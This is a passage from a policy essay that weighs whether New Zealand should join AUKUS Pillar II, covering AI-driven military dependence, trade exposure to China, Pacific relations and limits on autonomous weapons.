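A small state can be locked into one power's technology while its economy still depends on that power's rival. China is New Zealand's largest export market and can punish the country for moving too far into the American sphere. Steff acknowledged in 2023 that New Zealand's trade with China might suffer badly, but he still thought siding with the United States and Australia was the right long-term bet.

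### Will the gap narrow or widen?

Other chapters in the 2020 volume are more hopeful. According to Albasar, chapter 2 and chapter 4, which Steff co-wrote, predict that AI will narrow the gap between the great powers and technologically advanced smaller states. Raska also disputes the forecast of an American and Chinese "duopoly" and expects openings for other countries.

These predictions and Steff's warning can both be true. The new attack drones would narrow the gap between what New Zealand and a larger navy can do to each other, but they would also make New Zealand more dependent on the United States.

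Whether the gap itself narrows depends largely on how much advantage a slightly better system gives in a fight. In 2023 Steff quoted a British strategist who thought the distinction that mattered would be between "the best algorithm and the rest". If that is right, even a three-month lag could be fatal, and every small state is in trouble. Späth, by contrast, argues that the United States and China are in a race that rewards only the winner, but that other states can get AI good enough for their purposes without building a leading model.

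Späth seems right about most of what New Zealand needs. A slightly worse model can still find a fishing boat in a satellite image or predict when a helicopter needs a new part. The strategist's view fits direct contests better, such as a cyberattack in which one side's AI finds security holes faster than the other side's can close them. New Zealand would want the best model for that but might not be able to get it.

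The supply of good-enough models isn't guaranteed, either. Späth calls open models the great equaliser "for now", because their future depends on a contest between companies that want to protect their best models and others that try to reproduce them more cheaply. If open models' lag behind the best models grew from months to years, the case for a narrowing gap would be much weaker.

Computing power matters too. Sam Winter-Levy and Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, whom Gupta quotes, estimate that the United States and China have 90 percent of the world's computing power and employ 70 percent of the top machine-learning researchers. The two countries also attract more than twice as much AI investment as all other states combined. Steff and Burton hoped AI would make a country's power less dependent on its population. Späth agrees that population now counts for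 less, but he thinks computing capacity and access to data are taking its place, and those are even more concentrated than population.

An American test of Maven gives some support to both sides. Späth reports that a targeting cell of 20 people matched the speed and efficiency of a 2,000-person cell from the 2003 invasion of Iraq. New Zealand could easily find 20 people for such a job, though it could never have spared 2,000. But the American forces in Iran had the aircraft and missiles to strike 13,000 targets in 38 days. New Zealand would run out of weapons long before it had struck every target the AI could find, so AI of this kind adds far more to the larger force.

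### Managing dependence

Almost no one who writes about the problem thinks a small state can escape dependence altogether. Chatham House, the British institute of international affairs, concludes that not even the United States and China can be fully self-sufficient in AI. India's national programme has more than 38,000 specialised AI chips, all of them foreign. South Korea has committed $75 billion to AI of its own, but its national model still runs on Nvidia chips. New Zealand won't be any more self-sufficient than these countries. Späth therefore thinks states should choose among forms of "managed dependency", using several suppliers where they can and bargaining over the terms.

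Using several AI suppliers reduces some of the risks. A defence force that can switch between OpenAI, Google and Anthropic is protected if one of them goes bankrupt or changes its policy, but it is still exposed to decisions by the US government because all three are American. Adding a Chinese supplier would in theory solve that problem, but Chinese law requires companies to cooperate with the state's security services, and New Zealand's partners would object.

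An open-weight model on New Zealand's own computers would be a better reserve. Nobody abroad could switch it off, and it would keep working just as well while the country looked for a new supplier. The computers would still contain foreign chips, and the model would slowly go out of date. But a year-old model is much better than none, and a small state can afford to keep one ready.

Smaller countries can also pool their resources. Liu (2026), in *Away from the AI superpower arms race, towards trusted minilateral coalitions*, argues that middle powers have more leverage than their size suggests, because each controls some part of the AI supply chain. The Dutch company ASML makes machines that every producer of advanced chips needs. French, Israeli and Swedish firms and one American firm specialise in different parts of the optical components for AI chips. Liu argues that if such countries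 act together, a great power that puts pressure on one of them risks losing supplies from the others.

This is a good plan for the Netherlands, but New Zealand has no company like ASML and would have to offer its partners something else. Its best option may be the launch site on the Mahia Peninsula, where Rocket Lab launches small satellites over an almost empty ocean. A New Zealander founded Rocket Lab, but it is now an American company.

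## What Steff advises New Zealand to do, and the dispute over AUKUS

In 2018 Steff wanted New Zealand to prepare for AI mainly by getting organised at home. By 2023 he argued that it could not keep up without joining AUKUS Pillar II. New Zealand has followed some of his earlier advice, mostly slowly, and two successive governments have put off a decision on AUKUS.

### The 2018 proposals

Steff and Burton complained that the government's 2018 defence policy statement mentioned AI only once. The complaint was fair, given that they expected AI to affect nearly everything the NZDF does. But the same statement warned that AI and other advanced technologies would make it harder for the NZDF to work with sophisticated partners, which is the danger Steff has stressed most since. Officials had evidently seen the problem, though this did not commit them to addressing it.

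Steff and Burton thought a national AI strategy was the logical place to start. New Zealand was not unusually late at that point, since China had announced a strategy in 2017 but Australia and the United States had not. It had become unusually late by July 2025, when it published its own. That strategy is mostly about getting private businesses to use AI, whereas Steff and Burton had wanted a "whole-of-government and whole-of-society approach" that would bring in universities, industry and allies, with defence and security at the centre.

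They also proposed a government agency to oversee AI in security, defence and emergency response. Responsibility is still divided. The NZDF decides which AI tools its staff may use, while the foreign and defence ministries jointly advise ministers on AUKUS. New Zealand has few people who can judge a military AI system, so there is a good case for putting them in one office.

Steff and Burton said New Zealand should compete for the best foreign specialists and balance government and commercial research funding. They didn't say how much to spend, so it is hard to say whether the country has done enough. Foreign recruits suit a start-up better than a defence force, because anyone who handles allied secrets needs a security clearance.

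Most of the new money is for equipment. The Defence Capability Plan 2025 would spend NZ$12 billion and almost double the defence budget, to 2 percent of GDP, according to AAP's *Palestine, defence, aid in dispute this NZ election* (2026). Macaulay's *Is NZ defence and intelligence policy aligning with AUKUS* (2026) highlights NZ$100–300 million for long-range uncrewed aircraft to watch the ocean and NZ$300–600 million for space capabilities, partly to connect New Zealand to shared satellite networks. The government has also invited companies and universities to help design a system for long-duration surveillance of the southwest Pacific and the Southern Ocean. This is close to the cooperation Steff and Burton had in mind.

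They also wanted "culturally acceptable" rules for the use of data, partly because of policing. If an algorithm sends more police to an area, they will record more crime there, and the algorithm may then send even more police. In 2020 more than 20 government agencies signed an Algorithm Charter, promising to explain how they use algorithms and to check them for bias. The charter doesn't solve the military's problem, which is that much of the government data most useful to the NZDF is classified.

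New Zealand has probably done the most on autonomous weapons. In 2021 the government adopted a policy of pushing for new international law to ban some of these weapons and regulate others, which gives it the voice in international talks that Steff and Burton wanted.

The weakest proposal was to use free trade agreements to guarantee access to the best AI software. New Zealand signed a digital economy agreement with Singapore and Chile in 2020 that encourages ethical rules for AI, but it doesn't oblige anyone to sell New Zealand military AI such as targeting systems. Trade agreements normally let governments restrict exports for national security reasons, and advanced military AI is the kind of export they would restrict. Reliable access requires a defence arrangement, which Steff was recommending by 2023.

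### The case for Pillar II

Steff argued in The Diplomat in April 2023 that New Zealand should join AUKUS Pillar II, after its Labour government had floated the idea. He described the reaction from commentators, activists, former prime ministers and opposition politicians as "overwhelmingly negative". He acknowledged that New Zealand would mostly receive technology, which in Pillar II includes AI, quantum computing, undersea systems and hypersonic weapons. He repeated the argument for Australian readers in a Lowy Institute article, and for scholars in *The strategic case for New Zealand to join AUKUS Pillar 2* (2024), in the *Australian Journal of International Affairs*.

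Steff's main argument is that without Pillar II technology, New Zealand's forces would become less compatible with Australia's, and the country might eventually lose its place in Five Eyes. On a 2025 podcast for BusinessDesk, he compared forces without the new technology to First World War cavalry riding against tanks. His argument is a forecast, though the defence officials' 2026 warning about staying out of Project Arcadia, the shared command system, gives it some support.

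Steff's economic argument, also a forecast, is much less convincing. He thinks New Zealand's living standards may decline relative to its peers' if it can't get the technology. But a bank in Auckland doesn't need a defence pact to use the same AI models as a bank in Sydney. Pillar II contracts would help a few firms, though the sums announced so far are small. In May 2026 Britain named four suppliers that would share £3 million from a Pillar II competition for undersea systems, according to Squire Patton Boggs' *AUKUS announces its first Pillar II signature project*.

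Steff also argues that joining Pillar II would protect New Zealand's access to American technology if the world's technology splits into American and Chinese spheres, and he warned that the chance to join would not always be there. Nobody knows how far the split will go, but the AUKUS members can already trade much of their defence equipment with each other without export licences. In May 2026 they committed to widening that arrangement, as Squire Patton Boggs also reported. Joining Pillar II would not automatically bring New Zealand into the arrangement, because the United States wrote its exemption for Australia and Britain.

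His last argument is deterrence. In The Diplomat he pointed out that China's military spending grew tenfold between 1990 and 2020. He told Lowy's readers that AUKUS would increase the losses and risks China would face if it used force, and that New Zealand could contribute to that deterrence. Although the spending increase is documented, the deterrent effect is a forecast, and in 2024 he claimed only that the pact "may strengthen deterrence".

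A country of five million can add very little to AUKUS's deterrent effect on China, and Steff accepts that New Zealand is a small power in the region. His argument about Australia is stronger. New Zealand is obliged to help defend its ally, so its forces should be able to fight alongside Australia's. That argument would hold even if AUKUS did nothing to deter China.

### Trade with China

About 30 percent of New Zealand's exports went to China when Steff wrote in 2023. According to SpaceWar, former Labour prime minister Helen Clark has argued that taking part in AUKUS would threaten New Zealand's sovereignty and risk damaging relations with China. China's ambassador warned in 2024 that closer alignment with projects such as AUKUS would "inevitably" harm relations with China. Chatham House's *New Zealand should rethink its pivot towards the US* (2025) quotes the warning and concludes that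 the benefits of joining are unlikely to outweigh the disadvantages.

Steff accepts this risk as part of his long-term bet, and lists Norway, Sweden, Australia and South Korea as countries that have faced economic retaliation after angering Beijing. An article in The Conversation correctly adds that New Zealand trades more with the AUKUS members, Canada, Japan and South Korea combined than with China. That doesn't answer the objection, because China might stop buying New Zealand's goods if New Zealand joins Pillar II, whereas Canada and Japan won't stop if it stays out.

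Australia's experience is more useful to Steff. China restricted a range of Australian exports in 2020, after Canberra called for an inquiry into the origins of COVID-19 and more than a year before AUKUS existed. It lifted most of the restrictions in 2023 and 2024, while Australia was pressing ahead with the pact. So joining AUKUS doesn't reliably bring punishment. But China kept buying Australian iron ore throughout, because it had no easy substitute, and New Zealand probably sells nothing that China needs as badly.

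An estimate of the possible loss would help, but in 2024 Woodward complained in *Should New Zealand Join AUKUS Pillar II?* that nobody had publicly quantified the damage to trade or the cost of the technology.

### Standing in the Pacific

Some opponents are concerned less with China than with the Pacific islands. Sinclair (2025), in *Why New Zealand should not join AUKUS Pillar II*, argues that New Zealand has unusual influence there because of its Māori and Pacific communities, and that it would lose this influence by aligning with Australia, Britain and the United States. Sinclair cites surveys in which 63 percent of Tongan respondents named New Zealand as their most trusted partner and 95 percent of Samoan respondents called its influence positive. *Losing the Pacific to the Anglosphere* goes further, arguing that the strategy behind AUKUS is irreconcilable with the islands' idea of security,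 which puts climate, development and disarmament first.

These surveys show that New Zealand is trusted, but not how much of that trust it would lose by joining Pillar II. New Zealand earned that trust while it was already a member of Five Eyes. The islands may also care more about the nuclear-powered submarines of Pillar I, in which New Zealand would have no part, than about shared software.

Steff's nearest reply is that New Zealand's forces need to work smoothly with Australia's in humanitarian emergencies across Oceania, which will become more common as extreme weather gets worse. Island governments do want help in these emergencies, but a relief operation after a cyclone needs ships, helicopters and a shared radio channel, and New Zealand doesn't need hypersonic weapons technology to provide them.

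Supporters also ask the critics what they would do instead. Te Kuaka, a group of academics and lawyers, published an alternative before the 2026 election, described in Asia Pacific Report's *Te Kuaka advocacy group calls for NZ transparent, independent ‘Pacific foreign policy’* (2026). The group wants an independent foreign policy centred on the Pacific and on the Treaty of Waitangi, the 1840 agreement between Māori chiefs and the British Crown. Chatham House similarly recommends diplomacy, humanitarian work and closer ties with Asian and Pacific organisations. This is a serious plan for maintaining good relations with other countries, but it leaves open how New Zealand would protect its shipping if diplomacy failed.

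### What New Zealand already has

Chatham House also argues that New Zealand gets much of what it needs from existing arrangements. Besides Five Eyes, it belongs to the Five Power Defence Arrangements with Australia, Britain, Malaysia and Singapore, and it takes part in NATO's talks with four Indo-Pacific countries. Strengthening these would be less likely to provoke China.

Steff would answer that Pillar II and Five Eyes are a "package deal", so New Zealand can't count on staying in Five Eyes if it refuses to join Pillar II. Arcadia supports Steff's view that allies will make access to intelligence depend on shared technology, but it also shows that New Zealand can get such technology without joining AUKUS.

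Macaulay thinks New Zealand may be aligning with AUKUS "in all but name". The drones, satellites and data systems in the Defence Capability Plan closely match Pillar II's priorities, and connecting them to allied networks could leave New Zealand less free to make its own decisions in the Pacific. If so, Steff overestimates how much formal membership would add, and his critics overestimate how much independence New Zealand would keep by staying out.

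### Autonomous weapons

New Zealand's position in treaty talks doesn't by itself determine how much autonomy it would accept in a weapon it buys or a targeting system it shares with allies. Macaulay calls for a clearer public discussion of these limits. The NZDF's planned attack drones make this a practical question.

Steff's article in The Diplomat doesn't address this objection. In 2018 he and Burton expected that countries would come under pressure to adopt fully autonomous weapons once their rivals had them, and they noted that crossbows, submarines and bombers had met moral objections before armed forces widely adopted them. They also wrote that American rules prevented the deployment of fully autonomous weapons, but the Pentagon's directive requires senior officials to review such weapons and doesn't ban them. New Zealand therefore can't rely on its partners' rules to set the limits.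 It would have to set its own limits before joining, while it can still refuse.

### Does Pillar II deliver anything?

For most of its existence, Pillar II has been a list of promising technologies, so it is hard to say what New Zealand would gain. The three members announced their first "signature project" only on May 30, 2026, nearly five years after the pact. According to the Australian Department of Defence (2026), they will develop equipment for uncrewed undersea vehicles to carry, with delivery starting in 2027. Its uses will include surveillance, strikes, mine countermeasures and protecting seabed infrastructure.

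This would be useful to New Zealand, which depends on a few undersea cables for nearly all its internet traffic. But the benefit is much narrower than the one Steff described in 2023, when he presented Pillar II as the way to keep up with a revolution in warfare.

Other critics doubt that New Zealand has anything to offer in return. Steff disputes this in his 2024 article, and he has identified New Zealand firms that could take part, in fields including space launch, AI, cybersecurity and optical design. These firms show that the country has some suitable niche capabilities, but the three AUKUS members still have to want them enough to open their projects to a fourth country.

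### A choice between two sides?

Steff bases his case for AUKUS on the view of world politics in his book, *New Zealand’s Geopolitics and the US-China Competition*. Rolfe (2026), of Victoria University of Wellington, thinks that view is too narrow. In a review for *Contemporary Southeast Asia*, a journal of Singapore's ISEAS – Yusof Ishak Institute, he praises the book's detailed account of China's rise and of New Zealand's approach to its own security. But he objects that Steff gives smaller states only two choices, accepting Chinese dominance or resisting it, when most would like to do neither. Scholars who stress interdependence would look for arrangements in which states gain more from cooperation than from conflict or giving in. Rolfe also thinks Steff is perhaps too quick to dismiss ASEAN, the association of Southeast Asian states, for not being a military pact.

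The charge fits the book better than it fits the AUKUS articles. In The Diplomat, Steff called joining one of several options and asked for a debate. But he also wrote there about which side Wellington would "ultimately" stand on, and New Zealand's conduct suggests that it has more room to avoid choosing a side than this implies. It has joined an American military AI project, stayed out of AUKUS and kept China as its largest export market. Steff might well reply that this will work only until a war over Taiwan forces a choice.

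Rolfe's other main doubt, which is potentially more damaging, is that readers may already dismiss the book as outdated. It came out in late 2024, and he thinks that under Donald Trump's second administration the great powers may be dividing the world into spheres of influence. The United States could then concede China's claims in the Indo-Pacific. Rolfe considers this less likely than a world of shifting cooperation on particular issues. But if it happened, New Zealand would have risked its trade with China for the protection of a country that had lost interest in the region.

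In June 2025 the Pentagon was reviewing whether AUKUS fitted the president's America First agenda (RNZ, 2025), which gave at least one reason to worry about the partnership. New Zealand's defence minister, Judith Collins, said the review concerned only Pillar I. The three AUKUS defence ministers reaffirmed the whole partnership in May 2026, according to *AUKUS Defence Ministers’ meeting held in Singapore* (Australian Submarine Agency, 2026).

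### Where membership stands

New Zealand is still not a member of Pillar II. The Diplomat (2025) reported that Prime Minister Christopher Luxon said in August 2025 that the country was exploring with the AUKUS partners how it might take part. A briefing to ministers the month before, the New Zealand Ministry of Defence's *AUKUS Pillar II* (2025), shows that officials had met the partners twice in Canberra since October 2024 and were trying to narrow down possible projects. They had set aside no money because ministers had not decided to join. Officials redacted most of the rest of the briefing before publishing it, including which projects they had in mind. In February 2026 Macaulay reported that the government was still only assessing membership.

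The election of November 7, 2026 has made the outcome harder to predict. Labour's leader, Chris Hipkins, was prime minister when his defence minister first raised the idea of joining, but in a December 2024 statement published by Scoop, he promised that a government he led would not join either pillar of AUKUS. According to AAP, Labour also planned to review the spending in the Defence Capability Plan and to question New Zealand's alignment with the United States, though it remained committed to the alliance with Australia.

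Neither side won a majority. Luxon's centre-right coalition fell one seat short with 65, according to The Jerusalem Post's *New Zealand election final results leave Luxon's coalition one seat short*. He remains caretaker prime minister while he negotiates with the centrist Opportunity Party. The talks could run into 2027, according to Reuters' *New Zealand PM Luxon holds ‘constructive’ coalition talks with Opportunity’s Wong* (2026). If they fail, the country may have to vote again, according to Xinhua's *New Zealand PM says coalition negotiations could take time after election deadlock* (2026). By convention a caretaker government avoids major new commitments, so New Zealand is unlikely to decide on Pillar II before a new government takes office.
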